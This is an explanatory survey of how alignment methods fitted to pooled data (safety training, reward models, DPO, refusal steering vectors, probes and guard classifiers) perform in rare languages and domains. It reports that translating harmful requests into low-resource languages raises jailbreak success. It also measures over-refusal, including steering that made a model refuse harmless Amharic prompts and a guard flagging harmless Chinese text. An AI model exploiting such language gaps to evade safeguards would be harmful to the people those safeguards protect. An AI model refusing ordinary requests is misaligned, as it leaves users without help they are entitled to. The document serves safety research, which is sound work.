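# How alignment methods fitted to pooled data serve rare languages, dialects and domains

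## Alignment methods, pooled data and rare contexts

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, then learns how to behave. Alignment methods are the techniques developers use for that second stage, together with the checks they place around the finished model. For safety, the aim is a model that declines to help with violence or fraud but still answers ordinary questions. Developers fit nearly all of these methods to examples, and usually to pooled data, which combines examples from many contexts so that each context counts in proportion to its share. A context is the setting a prompt comes from, such as a language, dialect, subject domain or format. A rare context supplies a small share of the data, sometimes none.

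Alignment methods fitted to pooled data can serve rare contexts badly. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less often when they were translated into languages with little text online. Released models still show gaps between languages, though English is not always the safer one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Olmo 3.1 gave harmful answers to none of 200 English requests but to 13.7% of the translated versions, while Llama 3.3 failed most often in English.

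### Safety training

The simplest kind of safety training is supervised. People or other models write a good answer to each prompt, and training makes that answer more probable. For example, they might answer a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house with a short refusal, and a question from someone locked out of their own house with advice. Training pools the examples by lowering the average error over all of them. Each Swahili example counts as much as each English one, but there are far fewer Swahili examples.

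*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, lists such a mixture in full. Of 2,152,112 supervised prompts, 99,987 (4.6%) come from the only collection in the multilingual category. Three safety collections supply another 5.1%. Yong, Ermis and colleagues note in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) that most safety data are in English or Chinese. Safety examples in a rare language therefore probably make up a much smaller share of the mixture than either figure.

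Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. If annotators prefer a plain summary of a lease to one that invents a clause, the reward model should learn to give lower scores to summaries with invented clauses, even for leases that were not in the comparisons.

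In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues published 40,476 such comparisons for general helpfulness, after filtering out unsafe material. About a fifth are multilingual. They kept each language's share of that fifth close to its share in the source of the prompts, so Chinese makes up 30.2% of it and Indonesian 2.1%. That is roughly 170 Indonesian pairs, or 0.4% of the whole dataset. This is still generous for the field, since only one of the eight earlier preference sets in their comparison covers any language other than English.

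Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pair but trains the main model directly, without a reward model. Training makes the preferred lease summary more probable relative to the rejected one. It again minimizes the average loss over the whole pool. In the DPO data for *Olmo 3*, the multilingual collection supplies 6,523 of 259,922 prompts, or 2.5%.

### Steering vectors, probes and guard classifiers

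Some interventions leave the model's weights alone. While a model runs, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, its activations, at each of its layers. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to those activations to change behaviour. For refusal, the standard recipe takes the mean activation on harmful prompts, μ_H, and the mean on harmless prompts, μ_N, and uses the difference, scaled to length one:

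v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The vector v is called the refusal direction, or the harmfulness direction in some papers. Steering replaces an activation h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength. The dot product h·v scores how far each prompt lies towards the harmful side.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (5, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The direction from the harmless mean to the harmful one, scaled to length 1, is then (1, 0). A prompt at (2, 3) scores 2 along it. Adding the direction with λ = 3 moves the prompt to (5, 3), which gives it the same score as a typical harmful prompt and makes the model more likely to refuse. The two means are computed from pooled data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto pooled ten languages that are plentiful online, then tested the resulting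 direction on six scarce languages that were not in the pool.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that reads activations without changing them. It turns an activation into a score and gives a positive result when the score passes a threshold. In the two-number example, a probe for harmful prompts might use the first number as its score and 3 as its threshold. The data can be pooled both in fitting the score and in choosing the threshold.

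A probe that determines whether and how to steer is called a gate. Steering with a gate is a conditional intervention, meaning that it changes with the context or prompt. Aziz and colleagues built a gate that adds the refusal direction to prompts it classifies as harmful and removes it from the rest.

Guard classifiers are separate models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, usually before the main model replies or before the user sees the reply. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million labelled samples, of which 26.6% are in Chinese and 21.9% in English. The classifier supports up to 119 languages and dialects, yet all languages outside the thirteen most common in the set together make up 5.6% of the samples.

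The classifier's makers also had to stop it from reacting to surface wording, so they paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. The cake question is a hard negative, a harmless example worded to resemble a harmful one. Without hard negatives, a classifier can score well by treating certain words, or a certain script, as a sign of danger.

### Rarity in the data and number of speakers

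For languages, researchers usually summarise rarity with resource tiers, which group languages by how much text exists to train on. Developers seldom publish their training mixtures, so the tiers rest on a stand-in, most often a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Aziz and colleagues draw the lines as follows:

| Resource tier | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
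| High | above 1% | English, Polish, Japanese |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Thai, Persian |
| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba |

Languages in the same tier differ widely in their share of web pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 crawl, English had 40.6% of pages and Turkish 1.35%, which puts both in the high tier. Persian had 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%.

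Other schemes classify languages differently. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, puts Korean and Arabic in its top tier and Czech and Indonesian one tier down, even though Czech and Indonesian have larger shares of the crawl. It does so because the leading laboratories train specially for Korean and Arabic, and because automatic language detection probably undercounts Arabic, given its dialects and scripts. Two papers that report on "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested quite different sets of languages.

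None of these schemes measures how many people speak a language. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Chinese has 14.3% of the world's speakers but 5.6% of the pages, while German has 1.6% of the speakers and 5.7% of the pages.

Speaker numbers are just as poorly matched to resources among smaller languages. Ivanova, in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), gives Tajik 8.4 million first-language speakers and Bashkir 1.1 million, about an eighth as many. Both are in class 1 of a separate scale that runs from 0 (least resourced) to 5. Belarusian, with 5.1 million speakers, is in class 3, while Yoruba, with 47 million, is only in class 2. Script also matters, because related languages can be written differently. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand one another, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic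 alphabet, so much of the far larger supply of Persian text looks quite different from written Tajik.

Dialects and subject domains have no comparable tiers, and a count by language does not show them. English has the most data of any language, but a question about heart drugs that a nurse in Lagos types in English may still belong to a rare context.

### Measures

Most of the studies report some of the following:

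| Measure | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful refusal | share of harmful prompts that the model refuses | high |
| Harmless refusal | share of harmless prompts that the model refuses; also "over-refusal" | low |
| Selectivity | harmful refusal minus harmless refusal, in percentage points | high |
| Attack success rate | share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer; also "jailbreak success rate" | low |
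| AUROC | probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance | high |

The refusal rate on harmful requests and the attack success rate do not always add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a harmless reply, such as a muddled or irrelevant one. For Belarusian prompts, Ivanova found that a Qwen model complied with 24% of harmful requests but only 16% counted as successful attacks. The distinction matters more in languages a model handles poorly, because a low attack success rate there can reflect poor language ability rather than safety.

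Measuring selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, helps avoid the opposite mistake of treating indiscriminate refusal as safety. Aziz and colleagues applied AdaSteer, an existing steering method, to a Qwen model in Amharic. Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 4.4% to 71.9%, but refusal of harmless prompts rose from 5.4% to 81.6%. Selectivity therefore fell from −1.0 to −9.7, with the steered model refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

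AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks examples, not on its threshold. If the probe scores harmful prompts in a rare language between 2 and 2.5 and harmless ones between 0.5 and 1, its AUROC in that language is 1.0, because every harmful prompt outranks every harmless one. But the probe still misses all the harmful prompts, because its threshold is 3. A high AUROC in a rare context therefore shows that some threshold would work there, but it may not be the one in use.

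Any of these measures can also mislead when researchers compute it over pooled prompts. Suppose 99% of harmful prompts come from contexts where the model refuses 99% of them, and the other 1% come from a context where it refuses half:

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 50% = 98.5%

The high pooled rate hides the failure in the rare context. Even if the model stopped refusing there altogether, the pooled rate would only fall to 98.0%.

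Giving each context equal weight makes poor results more visible, since the average of 99% and 50% is 74.5%, but one low score still has little effect on the average when there are many contexts. Yong and colleagues recalculated harmlessness scores from an earlier test of models that are now old. Vicuna averaged 69.3 across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT looked safer than Google's PaLM-2 by average score (85.6 against 82.2) but less safe by lowest score (62.6 against 70.1).

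### Smaller benefit, no benefit and backfire

When people say that an intervention "fails" in a rare language, they can mean any of three outcomes. To distinguish them, we compare the same measure in the same context with and without the intervention, and call the change the gain. If the gain is positive but smaller than in other contexts, the rare context gets a smaller benefit. If it is near zero, there is no benefit. If it is negative, the intervention backfires and leaves the context worse off than no intervention would. Averaging over contexts can produce all three outcomes, and all three appeared in one experiment by Aziz and colleagues, who fitted their gate only on high-resource languages and used it on two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

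| Model and language | Selectivity without the gate | Selectivity with the gate | Gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Swahili | 13.9 | 46.0 | +32.1 | large benefit |
| Qwen, Amharic | −1.0 | 17.1 | +18.1 | smaller benefit |
| Llama, Amharic | 2.8 | 2.9 | +0.1 | no benefit |
| Llama, Swahili | 37.8 | 28.0 | −9.8 | backfire |

The final scores are not enough to work out the last column. The gate harmed Llama in Swahili and helped Qwen in Amharic, yet with the gate on, Llama in Swahili still scores higher, at 28.0 against 17.1. Studies that test only the finished model have the same problem, because a gap between languages could result from any of the three outcomes. The remedies differ, since withdrawing the intervention would hurt a rare context that gets a smaller benefit but help one where the intervention backfires.

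Alignment methods can also backfire on harmless prompts, which a test using only harmful prompts would miss. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, reports that a guard classifier trained only on English missed harmful prompts much more often when they were translated, which suggests a smaller benefit for other languages. Astroware first tried to fix this by translating the harmful training examples while leaving the harmless ones in English. The classifier then treated non-Latin script itself as evidence of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. One example from the developer's own account does not show how often this happened, but for anyone who typed that sentence, the guard was worse than having none. Astroware's eventual fix was to translate the harmful examples together with their harmless counterparts, so that each script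 appeared in both groups.

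## What theory predicts when one fit serves many contexts

Simple arithmetic shows when averaging over contexts gives a rare context a smaller benefit, no benefit or a backfire. Suppose an intervention has one adjustable number, θ, such as the strength of a push towards refusal, and θ = 0 means no intervention. Each context c has its own best setting, θ_c, and any other setting costs it a squared loss, (θ − θ_c)². A developer who pools the data minimises the average loss, in which each context counts by its share p_c:

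L(θ) = Σ p_c (θ − θ_c)²

The slope of L is 2 Σ p_c (θ − θ_c). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, and because the shares add up to 1, that happens at

θ* = Σ p_c θ_c

The best pooled setting is the mean of the contexts' best settings, weighted by each context's share of the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the equivalent result for a model that learns to predict people's ratings.

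If a common context has 95% of the data and a best setting of +1, and a rare context has 5% of the data and a best setting of −0.5, the pooled setting is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925.

| Intervention | Setting | Common loss | Rare loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Pooled fit | 0.925 | 0.01 | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| Equal weight for each context | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
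| Separate settings | +1 and −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who tracks only the average loss sees it fall by almost nine-tenths, while the rare context's loss rises eightfold. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, because the number of examples does not appear in the formula. Equal weighting raises the common context's loss considerably and still leaves the rare context worse off than no intervention. A worst-group objective, which minimises the loss of the worst-served context, also gives 0.25 here.

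A pooled fit can harm a rare context even when it adjusts the model in the right direction. If the context needs a smaller adjustment, the pooled fit overshoots, and the result is worse than no adjustment once the pooled one is more than twice what the context needs.

| Rare context's best setting | Pooled setting | Rare loss, no intervention | Rare loss, pooled fit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
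| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.04 | smaller benefit |
| 0.487 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.24 | no benefit |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.58 | backfire |

Equal weighting lowers the break-even point from 0.487 to 0.33. Contexts between those two values therefore benefit instead of being harmed, while contexts below 0.33 are still harmed, but less.

A conditional intervention can serve both contexts if its gate distinguishes them. In the first example, each rare prompt that the gate sends to the common setting has a loss of (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25, against 0.25 with no intervention. If the gate misroutes a fraction e of rare prompts, their average loss is 2.25e, which is below 0.25 only when e is below 1 in 9. The limit is much stricter for the common context because the pooled fit already serves it almost perfectly. The gate can misroute at most 1 in 400 common prompts if it is to serve that context at least as well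 as the pooled fit. Aziz and colleagues' gate sorts prompts by harmfulness instead of language, but misrouting does similar harm there, because a harmful prompt misclassified as harmless loses the refusal direction.

### Averaged vectors and shared thresholds

A steering vector fitted to pooled data is an average too, in many dimensions instead of one. Suppose each context has its own refusal direction of length 1, and the effect of adding a vector is its dot product with the context's own direction. If the two directions have a cosine of −0.2, meaning that they point slightly against each other, the pooled vector is 0.95 v_common + 0.05 v_rare, and its effect in the rare context is

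0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.14

In the common context the effect is 0.94. With a cosine of 0.3, the rare context gets about a third of the full effect. When the cosine is below about −0.05, the effect in the rare context is negative, so steering towards refusal would make the model refuse slightly less often there.

Equal weighting works better here than it did with a single number. It gives both contexts an effect of 0.4, because when two directions conflict only slightly, a third can partly align with both. The common context loses more than half of its effect. A developer could restore it by steering more strongly, but this carries some risk of side effects.

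This calculation assumes that each context supplies the same share of the harmful prompts as of the harmless ones. If English makes up 99% of the harmful prompts but 90% of the harmless ones, the difference between the pooled means also includes 0.09 times the difference between the average English activation and the average activation in the other languages, so the "harmfulness" direction partly encodes whether a prompt is in English. Astroware's guard classifier learned the opposite association, between non-English text and harm, when its non-English training examples were all harmful.

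How badly a shared threshold performs in a rare context depends on how far the scores there are shifted. Suppose that in the common context a probe's scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. Suppose also that the developer sets the threshold halfway between them, at 1.5. The table shows what happens in a rare context where every score is 1.5 lower or 1.5 higher.

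| Scores in the context | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the common context | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| 1.5 lower | 0.98 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 higher | 0.98 | 99.9% | 50% |

When scores shift down, the probe still helps, but less, since having no probe would catch nothing. When scores shift up, the probe backfires on harmless users, because half of their prompts now set off an alarm. Choosing the threshold on pooled data barely changes this. If 5% of the data come from the context with lower scores, and each context has as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, the threshold with the fewest total errors is 1.45, which raises the share of harmful prompts caught in the rare context from 50% to 52%.

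AUROC computed across contexts can reveal such a shift. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposed comparing positive examples from the general data with negative examples from one subgroup. In the row with higher scores, this means comparing harmful prompts from the common context, centred at 3, with harmless prompts from the rare context, centred at 1.5, and the AUROC drops to 0.86. Real probe scores shift in this way across languages in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) and across styles of medical writing in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026).

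### The case for pooling

So far the developer has known each context's best setting exactly. In practice developers estimate it from examples, and a rare context has few. If single examples scatter around the true value with variance σ², an estimate from n of them has variance σ²/n. The pooled estimate has almost no variance, because it rests on so much data, but it has a bias, b, equal to the distance between the pooled setting and the rare context's own best one. The separate estimate has the lower expected loss only when

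σ²/n < b²

Suppose the rare context's best setting is 0.9, close to the common context's 1. The pooled setting is 0.995, so b is 0.095 and b² is about 0.009. With σ = 1, the rare context needs more than 110 examples of its own before a separate fit beats the pooled one. With fewer, a separate fit would serve it worse, even though the pooled setting is slightly wrong for it. In the earlier example, where the best setting is −0.5, b² is 2.03 and a separate fit beats the pooled one with a single example. But it still needs more than four examples to beat no intervention, because the estimate is noisy.

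Developers can also blend the two estimates, giving the separate one a weight of b²/(b² + σ²/n). At the break-even point, each gets half the weight, and the expected loss is half that of either estimate alone. But b is unknown, and estimating it requires the same scarce examples.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, worked out the general version for federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train models together without sharing raw data. They used R² to measure how much the groups differ. R² is the average squared distance between each group's best model and the mean of those models, weighted by each group's share. With m groups and N total examples, pooling gives the best guaranteed error when R² is below roughly m/N (one divided by the average number of examples per group), and separate training does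 when R² is above that level. For labelled tasks, they suggest training both ways and keeping whichever has the lower test error.

Their result ignores constant factors, so it does not rule out a blend that does better in practice. The guarantee for individual groups also assumes groups of roughly similar size, but rare contexts are smaller by definition. Chen and colleagues note that a good average guarantees little for a small group. If the average excess loss is A, a group with share p could have a loss as high as A/p. In the first example, that ceiling is 0.107/0.05 = 2.14, and the rare context's actual loss is 2.03.

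The number of examples a rare context needs also depends on whether the developer is estimating a threshold, which is one number, or a direction, which has one number for each dimension of the activation. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 independent directions, and the harmful and harmless means lie 3 apart, as before. With n prompts of each kind, the midpoint between the means has a typical error of √(1/(2n)), and the estimated direction has a cosine of about 3/√(9 + 200/n) with the true one.

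| Prompts of each kind | Typical threshold error | Harmful prompts caught if the threshold is that much too high | Cosine of a newly estimated direction with the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 88% | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 91% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 92% | 0.90 |

With five prompts of each kind, a developer who keeps the pooled direction and resets only the threshold can raise the catch rate in the context with lower scores from 50% to nearly 90%. If the developer instead estimates a new direction from the same ten prompts, the means along it lie only 1.3 apart, and even a perfectly placed threshold catches just 74%. Resetting the threshold works only if the pooled direction still ranks the rare prompts correctly. Resetting the threshold is also harder when false alarms must be very rare, because finding the score that only 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts exceeds takes thousands of harmless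 prompts, unless the developer assumes that scores still follow a bell curve that far from the mean.

The figures for directions roughly hold for one real model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat from increasing numbers of paired examples and compared each with the vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at about 100 pairs and 0.95 at about 150. Where the individual pairs pointed in similar directions, the vectors settled with fewer pairs and steering was more reliable.

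### Hidden context and Borda count

Preference data add a complication, because annotators usually say only which of two answers is better, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what a reward model learns from such comparisons when its input omits something that affected the choices, such as the annotator's country, income or instructions. They call this missing information hidden context.

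A standard reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and predicts that people will prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))). Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to one of the alternatives.

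Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that minimizing the training loss ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average observed win rate. At the minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its Borda count. The predicted win rate always rises with the answer's score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

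Suppose people ask what to do about an eviction notice without saying where they live, and annotators compare three answers: a detailed account of country X's law, general advice with a note to check local rules, and a refusal. Annotators from X prefer them in that order. Annotators from elsewhere put the general advice first, the refusal second and the account of X's law last, because it is wrong for them.

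| Answer | Borda count, 60% from X | Borda count, 95% from X |
|---|---|---|
| X's law in detail | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| General advice | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.025 |

When 60% of annotators come from X, most annotators rank the detailed account of X's law first, but the general advice wins because everyone prefers it to a refusal and Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers. Once more than two-thirds of annotators come from X, the account of X's law wins, and everyone else gets the answer they ranked last. If the model tended to give general advice before training, training would have made it worse for them.

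The compromise can disappear even sooner. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce the annotators' choices to a majority vote before training, which replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of head-to-head majorities won. X's law wins both of its contests with 60%, so it comes first. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, would also choose X's law, because the method always picks an answer that beats every other by majority. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that this method has a better worst-case guarantee for average welfare than Borda count, but that guarantee does not protect a minority.

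Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so a model trained on ratings would include it, but in comparisons 80% of users would prefer an answer without it. The researchers also proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average value. Pooled comparisons do rank answers by average value if hidden context, such as a user's income, adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's value, but the ranking can be wrong when context affects some answers much more than others.

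They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The combined data given to a reward model doesn't include which criterion applied to each comparison. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

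| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both combined, cautious distributional model | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of that range. Answers that the two groups of annotators would score very differently have a wide range, so they fall in the ranking. This nearly halved the failures and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points, without anyone recording which instruction applied. The method requires the overlooked group's objections to show up as disagreement in the data, and a context that supplies almost no comparisons produces little disagreement.

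Conflicting preferences affect DPO the same way they affect a reward model. If 95% of comparisons for a prompt favour one answer and 5% the other, the loss is lowest when the trained model predicts the majority's choice with probability 0.95. From a starting value of 0.69, the loss then falls to 0.05 on the majority's comparisons and rises to 3.00 on the minority's. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, saw this pattern in two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. During DPO training, the models increasingly favoured the majority's preferred answers over the rejected ones. For minority preferences, this margin stayed negative and kept falling.

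### What these models leave out

The largest omission is that a neural network can behave differently in different contexts. The language of a prompt can be identified from its text, so training can in principle teach a single set of weights to respond differently to prompts in Amharic. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares one classifier shared by two groups with a separate classifier for each. If the groups' inputs never overlap and the shared classifier is flexible enough, splitting brings no benefit, because the shared classifier can already treat each group correctly. Splitting helps most when the two groups' inputs look alike but the right answers differ.

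By that reasoning, safety training should have the least trouble with languages in distinct scripts, more with dialects that share most of their words with the standard language, and the most with contexts the prompt doesn't reveal, such as the country of someone asking about an eviction notice. Stating the context can help in that last case. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a description of the annotator's group to the prompt so that the model can learn different preferences for different groups.

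A fixed steering vector lacks this flexibility because it adds the same numbers to every activation, and a fixed threshold lacks it too. The arithmetic above therefore applies more directly to both than to safety training.

Training may do little to make a network treat a rare context separately, even when the network could. Wang and colleagues showed that separate treatment can reduce average error by at most the rare context's share of the data multiplied by how much its right answers differ from those for the other data. For a context with 5% of the data, the reduction is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, however badly the shared model performs on it.

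Treating contexts separately can also keep rare ones from benefiting from data on common ones. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) analyses networks in which several tasks share one component. Tasks can harm one another if that component is too small. If it is large enough to hold a separate solution for each task, the harm disappears, but tasks with plenty of data also stop helping those with little. A large model might avoid applying English habits to Amharic and, for the same reason, learn little about Amharic from English.

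Wu and colleagues also found that pooling can hurt even when tasks have similar best settings. In one simulation, two tasks had almost the same correct solution, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but their inputs varied along different directions. Training them together made performance on the target task worse until the other task had enough data. The share-weighted mean does not capture this effect because it assumes that a given error is equally harmful in every context.

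A single reward model has a similar weakness because it scores every answer with the same weights. The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features ranks one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

These calculations all assume the contexts' best settings, and the −0.5 and the cosine of −0.2 are invented. Most contexts presumably need a push in the same direction to refuse clearly harmful requests, and differ mainly in how large it should be. Smaller benefits and overshooting are therefore more likely here than best settings with opposite signs.

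## Training experiments: language mix and group weights

Several research groups have changed the training data or the training objective and then measured how often attacks succeeded in each language. They ran these experiments because researchers can't work out by arithmetic alone how differently a network will learn to treat Slovenian and English prompts.

### Equal numbers of examples from each language

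The most direct remedy for a skewed pool is to stratify the data, taking a set number of examples from each context whatever its natural share. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built such a dataset, RefusEU, in twelve European languages for *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Each example has a harmful prompt, a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. Every language has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test prompts.

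The experiments applied DPO to two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using four mixes of languages. Other developers had already altered both models to stop them refusing requests, so almost any refusal after training must come from the new data. The table gives mean attack success on the test prompts, in per cent.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, six higher-resource languages | 8B, six lower-resource languages | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
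|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve, equally | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The lower-resource group contains Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. These languages have fairly plentiful data by world standards, and Aziz and colleagues, who group languages by their share of the web, place Polish in the top tier.

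The 70B results seem to make a clear case for stratified data. Slovenian scored 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training on the balanced mix. It scored 73.3% before training, so English-only training helped Slovenian less but did not backfire. The 19.8% is still much worse than the 7.4% that the ordinary Llama 70B scored before anyone removed its refusals.

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced data gave the lowest attack success at both model sizes, but in the table this holds at 8B only for the higher-resource languages. In the lower-resource languages, the balanced data gave the highest attack success of the four mixes at 8B, 6.0% against 3.3% for English alone.

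The balanced set was also twelve times larger than the English one, so its advantage at 70B could come from the number of examples as much as from the spread of languages. The mix without English allows a closer comparison, since it is only 8% smaller than the balanced set. At 70B, adding the English examples cut attack success in Polish from 8.25% to 0.55%, although the Polish data stayed the same. At 8B, adding them raised average attack success in the lower-resource languages from 2.9% to 6.0%. The difference between the two sizes could be due to model size or to ordinary variation between training runs, and one figure per mix is not enough to tell which.

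None of the four mixes resembles the usual pool, in which English might supply 90% of the examples and Latvian a fraction of 1%. A direct test of stratified data would keep the total number of examples fixed and change only each language's share.

### The same number of examples in different languages

A second set of runs does hold the total fixed. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on one language at a time, always with 2,889 examples, and tested each result in all twelve. Some of the attack success rates, in per cent:

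| Language of the test | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on French | Trained on Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 33.0 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 23.7 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

In four of the six languages, English examples protected users better than the same number of examples in the users' own language. Training on Latvian lowered attack success in every language, but the rate was still 35.0% in English and averaged 20.8% across all twelve languages, compared with 2.5% after training on English. How much an example helps a rare context therefore doesn't depend only on whether it comes from that context. The model presumably processes English far better than Latvian and learns more from each English example.

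Training on one language often helped with a related one. Training on Portuguese left Spanish at 2.1%, and training on Czech left Polish at 3.9%. But training on Slovak left Slovenian at 17.1%, so relatedness does not reliably predict how well training on one language will work for another.

The results in the English column are less impressive when the language of the reply is also considered. After English-only training, the 8B model often stopped answering in the language of the prompt, and the share of replies that did so fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe, but the person who asked may not be able to read it. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language, whichever mix it was trained on.

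RefusEU also pairs every prompt with a refusal, so a model can do well in training by refusing everything. The trained models did not refuse everything, as their scores on a multilingual exam changed by less than one percentage point. However, exam questions are easier to tell apart from harmful requests than harmless prompts that resemble them. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model trained on RefusEU, they found an attack success rate of 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which is in the dataset. Either the safety training had carried over to these languages or the model was refusing too much in them, and the test had no harmless prompts to show which.

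### Harmful prompts and harmless twins in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues built their own training data to measure both errors. They took a harmful English request, replaced the words that made it harmful with labelled blanks, and translated the resulting template. A language model then filled the blanks twice, once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones. For example, "How do I make [substance] at home?" might become a question about a nerve agent or about soap. Each language therefore gets harmful prompts and hard negatives that share the same wording outside the blanks, as in Astroware's eventual fix for its guard classifier.

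This process started from 2,500 English prompts and yielded nearly the same number of templates in each of 44 languages. The first stage of training was supervised learning on a mix in which general instructions supplied about three-quarters of the training signal. The second was DPO on answers the partly trained model had written. For the Swiss open model Apertus, the DPO data contained 58,272 pairs. In 91% of them, the prompt was harmless and a helpful answer was preferred to an unnecessary refusal.

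The tests covered 60 languages. The figures below are percentages, and "harmless refusal" here means refusal of the closely matched harmless prompts.

| Model | Stage | Attack success, all languages | Harmless refusal, English | Harmless refusal, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | before | 10.3 | 20.8 | 10.3 |
| | supervised | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| | then DPO | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
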